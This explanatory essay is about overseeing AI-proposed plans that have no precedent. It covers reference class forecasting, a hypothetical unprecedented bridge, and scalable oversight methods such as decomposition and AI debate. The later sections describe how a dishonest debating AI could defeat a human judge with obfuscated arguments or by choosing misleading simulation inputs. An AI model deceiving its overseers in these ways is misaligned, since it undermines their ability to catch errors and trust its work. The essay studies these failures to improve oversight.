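# How to oversee plans that have no precedent

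## Why review depends on precedent

Reviewing a plan means deciding, before anyone carries it out, whether it should go ahead. Research funders do this with grant applications, regulators with new drugs, company boards with investments, and public authorities with roads and buildings. The overseer is the person or body that must approve, refuse or amend the plan and answer for the decision afterwards. Most overseers rely on precedent, which means they know at least roughly how similar plans have turned out. An AI system can now propose a plan for which nobody has that knowledge, and the overseer must still decide whether to approve it, refuse it or amend it.

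### What past cases do for a reviewer

An editor judging the manuscript of a crime novel recalls similar books and how often they sold well, looks for the faults that usually make such books fail, and considers the author's earlier sales. The editor's own impression of the manuscript should come only after these steps. Grant panels and bridge inspectors work in much the same way, though seldom in that order and often without noticing.

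The similar books are a reference class, a set of past cases close enough to the new one that a reviewer can predict its outcome from theirs. The share of them that sold well is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) separated this kind of information from what a forecaster knows about the single case, such as the book's plot and style. A prediction based on the outcomes of similar cases is now called the outside view, and one based on the details of the plan itself is called the inside view.

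An estimate based on a plan's details can differ greatly from one based on similar past projects. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and their answers clustered around two years. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls asking the team's curriculum expert about other groups that had started from scratch. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished, and could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The expert had already known this but had still guessed about two years, like everyone else. The book took eight more years, and the ministry that had wanted it never used it.

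Kahneman and Tversky advised reviewers to start from the average of the class and move towards their own impression only as far as such impressions have predicted outcomes before. If *m* is the class average, *x* the estimate based on the details, and *r* a number from 0 (impressions have predicted nothing) to 1 (they have predicted perfectly), the forecast is *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*). In the textbook case, if *m* is 8.5 years (the average for teams that finished), *x* is two years (the inside view) and *r* is 0.2 (chosen only for illustration), the forecast is 7.2 years. The true figure came very close to the class average, but by Kahneman's own account this was a fluke.

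The method needs past cases because both *m* and *r* come from them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, as an insurer does with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations where nobody can form such a group because the case is "in a high degree unique". Kahneman and Tversky accepted that such cases exist, and gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They thought an expert predicting these has only the details of the case to work from.

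Knight added two qualifications. First, someone who faces a single case has to act on some estimate of the odds, even if no measured frequency supports it, so uncertainty does not excuse anyone from deciding. Second, even when the cases have nothing in common, one person's decisions about them form a class, so a reviewer who has no record of similar plans may still have a record of the proposer's past decisions.

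Knight's usage never replaced the ordinary one. From here on, "risk" has its everyday meaning, the chance that a plan fails or does harm, whether or not anyone can measure it.

People also see problems as unique when they are not. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency among decision makers to consider their problems unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The textbook team did this even though one member remembered a relevant record. A proposer's claim that a plan has no precedent therefore deserves some suspicion. Deciding how similar a past case must be to count as precedent is a separate problem. Still, some plans do lack precedent, in different ways.

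### Three ways to lack a precedent

A plan may lack precedent because there are too few similar cases, because it combines familiar parts in a way nobody has tried, or because it relies on concepts the reviewer lacks. AI systems have produced examples of each, some well before the current generation of language models.

A shortage of cases is the simplest of these. In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, the Space Technology 5 mission, carrying an antenna that no engineer had drawn. Linden, Hornby and colleagues developed it with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that assembles candidate designs from bits of wire, scores each in a simulator, and varies the best to make new ones. A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of the conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency and a pair of the evolved ones reached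 93%. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team evolved and prototyped a new design within a month.

A reviewer at NASA had some record to consult. Engineers had experimented with evolved antennas since the early 1990s, and Derek Linden, one of the inventors, said in Microwave Journal's *JEM Engineering builds antenna for space* that the designs, however "crazy and haphazard" they looked, had nearly always worked as simulated. But this was an inventor's recollection of work on the ground, and no computer-evolved hardware had flown in space. Engineers settled the matter by testing the antenna in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, where measurements confirmed that it met the mission's requirements.

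In physics, a new design can combine familiar parts in a way nobody has tried. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and compares the light that returns. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) asked whether a computer could find a better layout of the same kinds of mirrors, beamsplitters and lasers. Ten optical elements can be laid out in more than 100 million ways. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that people had explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in sixty years of research.

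The program searched by adjusting the settings of a general-purpose grid of optical parts. Each setting could take any value in a continuous range, and different settings turned the grid into different layouts. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the search had found 50 designs that beat the planned next-generation detector in simulation. Krenn and colleagues had first tuned more than 50 parameters of the human design for each range of frequencies, so a new design could beat it only by having a better layout.

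Physicists who knew every component could not at first see why the results worked. Rana Adhikari, one of the three researchers, had earlier led the team that optimised LIGO, yet he recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that he would have told a student who proposed one such design "that's ridiculous". It took months to work out that the program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before reaching the detector. The ring probably exploits a principle that Russian physicists had described decades before but nobody had tried in an experiment. Mario Krenn also felt sure that a computer-designed experiment on quantum entanglement was wrong. A mathematical analysis supported the design, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and found that it worked.

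In these cases the explanation, once found, used physics that people already had. In strategy, the idea itself has sometimes been missing. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The professional player Fan Hui, quoted in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, said that the move went against all conventional teaching. Everyone watching could see the move and knew the rules, but they lacked the understanding of the game that would have shown them why it was good.

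Chess gives firmer evidence that such gaps exist, and that people can sometimes close them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, for concepts that were absent from human play but teachable. They then tested four grandmasters, who are among the best players in the world, on positions that turned on these concepts, before and after showing them AlphaZero's choices. The share of positions that each grandmaster solved rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. The sample was small, and the researchers had kept only concepts that looked teachable, so the experiment provides no evidence about concepts that are not.

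These gaps need different remedies. More cases would have helped NASA's reviewers but would have done little for the commentators in Seoul, who already had centuries of Go precedent to draw on and were misled by it.

### Novelty, risk and difficulty

Novelty is how far a plan departs from existing work. It is different from risk, as the cases above show. Kahneman's textbook was an ordinary kind of project with about a 40 percent chance of never being finished. The evolved antenna was unlike anything in orbit, but by the time it flew it had little chance of missing its specification.

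AlphaGo calculates novelty and risk separately. The program estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose move 37, which is a measure of novelty. A different part of the program, described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, predicted who would win from a given position, which bears on risk. Two games later, Lee Sedol won with an equally improbable move, so people can also produce plans without precedent.

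Novelty is some reason for caution. Hassabis points out that anyone can play an original move in Go by playing at random, and nearly all such moves are bad. The same is presumably true of random arrangements of wire or mirrors. But a person or a program has selected the designs that reach an overseer, so their risk depends mostly on how good the selection was. Krenn and colleagues found that when their program scored a detector at too few frequencies, it often produced pathological designs that did well at those frequencies but were useless as detectors. An overseer who saw only the scores could not have known this. Novelty reliably removes the evidence an overseer would use to estimate a design's risk, but it does not necessarily raise the risk itself.

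Difficulty, the skill and effort needed to carry out a plan, is also separate from novelty. LIGO took more than twenty years from the start of construction to its first detection, and building another copy would still be very hard, though hardly novel. Move 37 was novel, but carrying it out only required placing a stone on the board.

### Why the question is current

Plans without precedent used to be rare, and reviewers could question the people who proposed them at length. Both conditions are weakening. AI systems now take research from the choice of a problem to a finished manuscript, and checking has not kept pace. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems, most of them built on language models. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had released the records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported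 any method for verifying that a result was new. The sample is small and the survey treats its rates as indicative, but a reviewer who cannot establish whether an idea is new will struggle to judge what its novelty implies.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, follow the trend further in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which discusses using AI systems to research how to make later AI systems safe. In their sketch, people at first set the direction and make the hard judgments. Later, the AI systems invent whole lines of research and increasingly write the safety assessments too, using concepts that drift away from the ones people know. The human researchers then judge results, steer and allocate resources, a role that Bowkis and colleagues liken to a funding body's.

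A funding body can review work without a precedent if the work is easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and competent experts may disagree about it. Much of the research they consider is fuzzy, and they argue that mistakes in AI-generated work will be harder to catch than human ones. The examples from antennas, optics and Go were all at the crisp end, because results could be checked with a test chamber, a simulator that physicists trusted, or a final score. Plans are hardest to oversee when they have neither a precedent nor a check of this kind.

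### A bridge nobody has built

In a hypothetical case, a road authority needs a two-kilometre bridge across an estuary. It could commission a suspension bridge, a type with a long record and a predictable price. An AI system instead proposes a type of bridge that nobody has built, with a thin deck held in a web of crossing cables and no towers in the water. Its estimated cost is a third lower, and the proposal comes with several thousand pages of calculations and simulations.

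The proposal lacks precedent in three ways. No other long bridge has this form. The steel, cables and anchorages are standard, but no one has joined them like this. And the argument that the deck will stay steady in high wind depends on a quantity the AI system devised, which the authority's engineers can compute but cannot relate to anything they know. They can test cables and models of the deck, but they cannot test the whole bridge or observe it through a century of storms and lorries before they sign. If they approve a bad design, people may die, and if they refuse a good one, the public will pay 50% more for a crossing that is no better.

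There are five views on what the authority should do:

- Every plan, this one included, belongs to some reference class, and the authority should start from the record of that class.
- The authority can judge the design through its parts, by splitting the question into smaller ones that engineers can answer and by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of whatever remains in dispute.
- Evidence should come from staged trials, in which the result of each small test decides whether the next and larger step may go ahead, and from many small bets in place of one large one.
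- The authority should approve only what its own engineers understand, and refuse the bridge for as long as the wind argument stays opaque to them.
- AI evaluators should predict how the bridge will turn out, and the authority should give their forecasts as much weight as their past accuracy has earned.

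## The view that every plan belongs to some reference class

On this view, the road authority should first ask what happened to other bridges, and only then look at the wind calculations. The case for this approach comes mainly from Kahneman and Tversky, the business scholar Dan Lovallo and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. They argue that planners think their project is unique, ignore the record of similar ones, and so predictably underestimate the time and money it will take. An overseer who knows the usual size of the error can correct for it without understanding the plan, which makes the approach attractive when the plan comes from an AI system.

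### Why planners underestimate

Kahneman and Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy. They noted that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after finishing many others late, and that people often make this error even when they are penalized for it. The error arises partly because planners give little thought to mishaps that are individually unlikely but numerous. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather stays normal. If twenty independent mishaps each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Planners who add a margin for delay seldom add enough, because they stay too close to their first estimate. Records of how late similar buildings opened include the effect of every mishap, even those nobody would have thought to list.

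Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that cost overruns averaged 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If poor data were to blame, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as the data improved. Flyvbjerg blames both optimism and deliberate distortion, because cities compete for national funds and honest estimates lose to distorted ones. Lovallo and Kahneman had written about the optimism, and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, replied that they underrated the "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. An overseer doesn't need to decide which cause is at work, since past outcomes reflect both.

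### Reference class forecasting

The UK Department for Transport adopted a formal version of the method in 2004, based on work by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi. With the adjustment that Kahneman and Tversky recommend, it has four steps:

1. Choose the class. It must be large enough for statistics and narrow enough that its members resemble the plan. The department's categories included roads, rail, and bridges and tunnels, because statistical tests showed a similar risk of overrun within each.
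2. Obtain the distribution of outcomes. The class for roads held 172 finished projects. In 40% of them the overrun was 10% or less, and in 80% it was 32% or less.
3. Place the plan in the distribution. The overseer decides how large a chance of overrun is acceptable and adds the matching percentage, called an uplift, to the estimate. For bridges and tunnels the uplift is 23% if an even chance is acceptable, and 55% if the chance must be no more than one in five.
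4. Adjust for evidence about this plan. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller uplift only to planners who can show that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did.

Finding good data takes the most time, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The professional body PMI (2026) reports that Alexander Budzier, who works with Flyvbjerg, now has records of more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries. Even an informal comparison can cast doubt on a forecast. McKinsey Quarterly describes an investment team that expected a return of about 50% from one investment. When the team members filled in a table of similar investments, they saw that this was more than double what the most similar ones had earned.

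For the last step, Kahneman and Tversky need *r*, a measure of how well impressions have predicted outcomes. An editor without records can estimate *r* by judging how often they would correctly pick which of two books will sell more. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives a rough *r*, so 80% gives 0.6. If the editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies and its class averages 4,000, the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. The details of a case also narrow the range of likely outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard assumptions, the width of the range is multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), so when *r* is 0.4 the range is still 92% as wide as the range for the whole class.

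The engineering firm Arup first put the British uplifts to practical use in October 2004, when it reviewed a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup estimated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50% chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The comparison is rough because the scheme had changed, but Arup's outside view was closer than the promoters' estimate, though still far too low. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes the last step of the method as considering whether a project is more or less risky than its class. Arup had warned in 2004 that this one was riskier because its design was at such an early stage.

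### How unique are unique projects?

Planners who think their project is unique have no reason to look for its reference class. PMI's standard definition of a project encourages this belief, since a unique result is one of its two criteria. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues examined whether the belief is associated with worse results. They collected records of estimated and actual performance from 34 organisations. Then they asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

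Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra rating point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. That makes the expected overrun 45 percentage points higher for a project rated 10 than for one rated 1. The researchers estimated that the chance of an extreme overrun, at least 76% above budget, was 37% at the top of the scale and 1% at the bottom.

In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues searched 6,219 other projects for precedents for the 59 that managers had rated 7 or higher for uniqueness. They found a similar project in the same organisation or industry for every one. One manager who gave the top rating was installing a standard warehouse package that the company already ran at nearly 1,000 sites. The manager explained that nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before.

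Overruns may have led managers to call their projects unique, rather than the reverse. They gave their ratings after the projects had ended, and someone whose budget had doubled might well decide that the project was one of a kind. The researchers argue against this reading but cannot rule it out statistically. They also found no significant link between the ratings and delays or benefits, for which they had fewer data. The bigger limitation for an overseer is that every project that managers called unique turned out to have a precedent. The study is therefore good evidence that such claims are usually wrong, but it provides no evidence about how to forecast the outcome of a plan that really has no precedent.

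Flyvbjerg and colleagues think truly unique projects hardly exist. NASA's leaders denied that even the Apollo programme was exceptional, since the technology already existed from hundreds of earlier spaceflights. When an executive gave text messaging as an example of a unique project, colleagues answered that the telegraph, telephone and fax machine had come before it. But if the telegraph is a precedent for text messages, almost everything has a precedent, and an overseer still has to find out whether such a distant precedent helps predict how a plan will turn out.

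### Analogies in strategy

Strategic decisions seldom have many completed examples to compare with, so forecasters rely on a few analogies. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether experts predict better when they use analogies systematically. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and disguised any whose outcome the experts might know. Each description listed three to six possible outcomes.

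Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and noted which of the possible outcomes it matched. The researchers, not the experts, then made the forecast by taking the outcome of the most similar case.

Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies 46%. Accuracy with analogies rose to 60% among experts who had thought of at least two and had direct experience of the closest one. Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts, most of all in the dam dispute, where accuracy rose from 50% to 92%. In the nurses' dispute, accuracy fell from 73% to 57%. In the takeover, only one of the twelve forecasts from analogies was right, though random guessing would have got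 about three right.

Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gain. Still, the result is direct evidence that precedent helps in strategy, where unaided experts did little better than chance. But the method produces no forecast when an expert looks for analogies and can think of none, which happened 44 times.

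### Three classes for one bridge

The road authority has the opposite problem, because its bridge belongs to several classes. Suppose that 2% of large bridges fail, compared with 10% of first-of-a-kind structures and 40% of computer-optimised designs. A structure fails if its owner must close or rebuild it early. These rates and the following sums are invented. The suspension bridge would cost £300 million and has a 2% chance of failure. The new design would cost £200 million. If either failed, it would cost a further £500 million.

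The new design saves £100 million at the start. If its failure rate is *p*, it adds an expected loss of (*p* − 0.02) × £500 million.

| Reference class | Failure rate | Added expected loss | Result of choosing the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bridges | 2% | none | £100 million better |
| First-of-a-kind structures | 10% | £40 million | £60 million better |
| Computer-optimised designs | 40% | £190 million | £90 million worse |

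Every row describes the same bridge. The authority should approve it if the failure rate is below 22%, but whether it is depends on which class the authority picks. If a failure would cost more than £1.25 billion, as it might if people died, the authority should refuse the bridge even if it uses the 10% class. It can't settle the matter by using the class of bridges with all three features, because that class has no members.

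### Who picks the class?

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in 1876 that any single thing belongs to indefinitely many classes, and Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its name in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This does not help the authority, because first-of-a-kind structures and computer-optimised designs only partly overlap, so neither class is narrower than the other.

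Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that the problem arises for the main rival interpretations of probability, not only for the view that probability is a frequency. An engineer who wants a reasonable degree of belief that the bridge will fail must still decide which facts about it to take into account. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that there is one probability of failure given that the structure is a large bridge and another given that it is the first of its kind. This removes the question of which figure is the true one, but the authority still has to choose one to act on.

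People with a stake in a plan will choose the reference class that favours their side. A contractor who wants to build the new bridge design will cite large bridges, a rival will cite computer-optimised designs, and both can say that they are taking the outside view. People can also do this unintentionally, by stopping at the first comparison that suits them. Green and Armstrong give the example of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved. Officials considered the British port of Milford Haven the most comparable site and did not consider others, although it had not operated long enough to prove safe. In 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

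The best protection is to fix the reference class before anyone has a stake in it. From August 2004, British local authorities that wanted money for a transport scheme had to use the government's published uplift for that type of scheme. This works only for the types listed. For unusual civil engineering, the table gave only a range from 6% to 66%.

Another reply is to combine the classes. If the authority gives the three classes weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, in the order of the table, the failure rate is 12% and the new design wins. If it reverses the weights, the rate is 23.4% and the design loses. Averaging keeps the authority from relying entirely on one bad comparison, but people who disagreed about which class to use will now disagree about the weights.

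The choice of class may matter less for cost. Kahneman and Tversky observed that projects too different to compare by price can often be compared by percentage overrun, which depends more on how realistic planners are than on the technology. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), which covers 23 types of project, reports that the pattern of overruns does not depend on how the projects are sorted. The authority can therefore use past overruns to help estimate the price of a bridge nobody has built. If the suspension bridge ran over by the typical 23%, the new design would have to run over by about 85% to cost as much. The risk of collapse can't be compared across projects in this way, because planners' realism has little effect on whether a deck stays steady in the wind.

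### Disasters and breakthroughs

A reference class can also be the right one but too small to show how often its members fail. If 2% of large bridges fail, there is a 55% chance that a sample of thirty contains no failures. An overseer who sees thirty sound bridges cannot exclude, with the usual 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 9.5%. Thirty sound bridges are therefore barely enough to rule out the 10% failure rate in the table, and twenty would be too few.

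Rare cases matter a great deal in project costs. Of the IT projects with cost data, 16% had extreme overruns, compared with the 0.7% expected under a bell curve. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that the danger lies mostly in such extremes. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Kahneman and Tversky argue that forecasters who try to predict exceptional outcomes will catch a few only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional. This is a good argument for a publisher, who loses money from either kind of error, but a weaker one for a road authority, which might accept several needless refusals to avoid one collapse.

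Past failures can also make a plan that will succeed look hopeless. In the autumn of 1903, Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wright brothers flew. A forecast based on earlier attempts at powered flight would have given the Wrights almost no chance. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) use flight to argue that people reason from theories that go beyond the existing data, and that these theories lead them to experiments that produce new data. The Wrights thought that control was the unsolved problem, and they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they had built. Earlier failures were poor evidence about their machine because the machines that failed were built on other ideas. The same objection applies to AI models trained on past outcomes.

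Felin and Holweg also doubt that AI systems can produce real novelty, though move 37 and the new detector designs are evidence against this. Their point about the record does not depend on that claim. But flight is a famous example because it worked, and the inventors of perpetual motion machines had theories too. A low base rate was a fair guide to the chances of most people who tried to fly. The Wrights also did not belong only to the class of failures. They had made hundreds of controlled glides in 1902, and an overseer who knew this would have had good reason to rate their chances well above the average. The example is a strong argument against stopping at the base rate, but it gives little reason not to start there. It is hard to decide how far to move from the base rate, because *r* comes from past predictions and a new theory has none.

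### A distant class as a starting point

The Swedish government faced a case with almost no precedent when it had to decide how much to charge the nuclear industry for dismantling its reactors and storing the waste for centuries. Flyvbjerg at first declined to help because he lacked data. But the official in charge found it odd that the government's consultants put the risk of a cost overrun below the figure Flyvbjerg had published for transport projects such as roads and railways, which people have been building for generations. The official proposed using the transport figure as a floor and adjusting the industry's payments as experience accumulated, and this became national policy.

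The road authority can reason the same way. It does not know whether the new design's failure rate is nearer 10% or 40%, but until someone produces evidence that the design is safer than familiar bridges, it should not assume a rate below 2%. It can therefore immediately reject any proposal that would be worthwhile only if the failure rate were 1%.

Kahneman calls such a figure a baseline prediction, the guess to make when only the category is known. If all we know about a woman is that she lives in New York, the average height of women there is a good guess at hers. If we then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, we should guess higher. The authority needs comparable evidence about the bridge to adjust its own baseline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise planners who find no direct precedent to break the project into modules that have records. The steel,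 the cables and the anchorages have such records, but the wind argument does not.

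## The view that a plan can be judged through its parts and through debate

On this view, people can often check an unprecedented plan one step at a time. The wind argument has no track record, but an engineer who cannot tell whether the whole argument is right may still be able to tell whether a sum is correct, or whether a cable in the simulation weighs as much as the one in the supplier's catalogue.

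Researchers call the methods for doing this scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI work that people cannot judge unaided, often because it would take too long. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that these methods are mainly useful when people could understand any one action if they spent long enough on it, but can't spend that long on every one. The road authority is partly in this position. Its engineers might get through several thousand pages in a few years, but they have to decide sooner.

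### Splitting the question

Decomposition means splitting a question that is too hard to judge into smaller ones that people can judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned it into a way of training AI systems, called iterated amplification. A person, H, works with several copies of an AI system, X:

1. H thinks of a sub-question whose answer would help with the main question.
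2. A copy of X answers it.
3. H repeats this a few times and combines the answers into an answer to the main question.
4. X learns to give that final answer directly.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only easy questions. Once X has learned those, H can use X's answers to work out slightly harder ones, which X then learns too. If all goes well, X comes to approximate the conclusions of an enormous team of copies of H. The standard for a good answer comes from how H splits the questions and combines the results, so nobody needs an outside measure.

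The method assumes that H working with several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. X learned almost as fast as a system trained on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program stood in for H, and each problem had a known way to split it, so the results don't show whether people can split up real problems.

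*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which applies the idea to judging results. A person first trains AI systems on narrow tasks, then uses them as assistants when judging the work of a more capable system. If that system writes novels, one assistant might summarise the plot, another check the grammar and a third follow how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel. The method relies on the assumption that judging a result is usually easier than producing it.

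The list of parts has to be complete, because a system in training may do anything in any aspect that nobody assesses. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI system propose the list and another look for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants grow at each level. If mistakes don't grow, the case for trusting the final system resembles a proof by induction, in which each system is reliable because a reliable earlier system helped to judge it.

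### The bridge in parts

An overseer can use the same kind of splitting to reach a single decision. Christiano and colleagues, for example, divide the choice between two public transport designs into usefulness, cost and risk, and then divide each of these again. One of the smallest tasks is to find comparable projects and estimate what they cost, and the next is to work out how this project differs from them. The overseer therefore still uses the outside view, but looks for a reference class for each part when the whole plan has none.

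The bridge might break down like this:

| Final question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Can the cables carry the deck, the traffic and ice? | Standard calculations and cable tests |
| Did the program solve its equations correctly? | Checks on the calculation |
| How far will the cost exceed the estimate? | Records of overruns on other projects |
| How strong will the wind be at this site? | Weather records, and judgement about storms beyond them |
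| Will the new cable joints last a century? | Laboratory tests, and judgement about how much a short test reveals |
| Does a small model in a wind tunnel move as the full deck would? | Judgement from experience with other decks |
| Does the AI system's new quantity really measure steadiness? | Judgement, since nobody has built a deck that relies on it |
| Has everyone overlooked some way for the bridge to fail? | Judgement from experience of past failures |

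Calculations, tests and records can settle the first three questions. The other five depend at least partly on experience, and all five are relevant to the bridge's safety. Someone must also combine the answers, which involves value judgements, such as how much extra risk a saving of £100 million would justify.

### How a debate works

Full decomposition needs an answer to every final question. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed, needs an answer to only one. Two AI systems, conventionally called Alice and Bob, compete under these rules:

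1. Both receive the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most useful true information.
4. One wins and the other loses, and training makes each better at winning.

The two debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The judge needs to understand only the last point in dispute, not the whole subject. Most people cannot tell whether a Go champion's move is good, but if another strong player replies and the two play to the end, even a novice can count the score.

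Honest play is meant to win because, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend the lie wherever the opponent attacks it, often with further lies, and the opponent needs to find only one that the judge can see through. This works only if the judge accepts that refuting one point is enough, unlike in competitive debating, where speakers lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered. If a question is too hard, a debater can also win by admitting this and showing why. Irving and colleagues regard their claim as a hypothesis about people and AI systems, which only experiments with judges can test.

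Suppose that Alice defends the wind argument:

```
The deck stays steady in any wind expected in a century
├─ A. The forecast of winds at the site is right
│   ├─ A1. The weather records are accurate
│   └─ A2. The forecast allows for storms beyond the record
├─ B. The simulation shows how the deck will move        <- Bob disputes B
│   ├─ B1. The program solved its equations correctly
│   └─ B2. The simulated deck matches the drawings       <- Bob disputes B2
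└─ C. Movement of that size will not damage the bridge
    ├─ C1. The joints can bend that far
    └─ C2. The steel will not weaken over a century
```

In a full decomposition, someone answers all six final questions and combines the results. In the debate, Bob disputes B and then B2, saying that the simulated deck leaves out the weight of the road surface. The judge compares the simulation with the drawings. If Bob is right, the argument fails. If he is wrong, Alice wins, and the judge also has some reason to trust the other five final claims, since Bob was looking for the weakest point and chose none of them.

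Debate saves little work in a tree this small. If each claim split into ten, six levels deep, there would be a million final questions, but the debate would still end at only one of them. Debate also helps when there are too many possible sub-questions for a person to think of the right one, because a strong opponent will search for it.

### What a judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues estimated the power of debate by replacing the human judge with a simple computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the program can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether some route visits every point in a network exactly once. Each round of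 reply and counter-reply allows it to handle harder questions.

If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the program can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, which would take far too long to compute directly.

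Counting prime numbers shows why so little checking can be enough. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. At least one of them is wrong, so Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After at most seven rounds, she has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge divides 91 by 7. Doubling the range adds only one round.

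Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one step that is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, the result Alice gave for it and the two inputs to it. For a calculation of *s* elementary steps, this comes to at most log₂ *s* + 3 binary digits, or 33 for a billion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

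This is a strong result about calculations, but the authority also needs to know whether the equations describe real wind, and that is not a step in the calculation. If a simulation includes random gusts, a dishonest Alice could also make a dangerous deck seem steady by choosing gusts that each look plausible but together are extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues found no natural way for a debate to rule this out.

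The PSPACE result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters must then write out in full an argument that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Debaters can avoid writing everything out by following a single path through the tree, but a dishonest debater can exploit this.

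### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano asked people to debate physics problems in front of judges who were not experts. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020).

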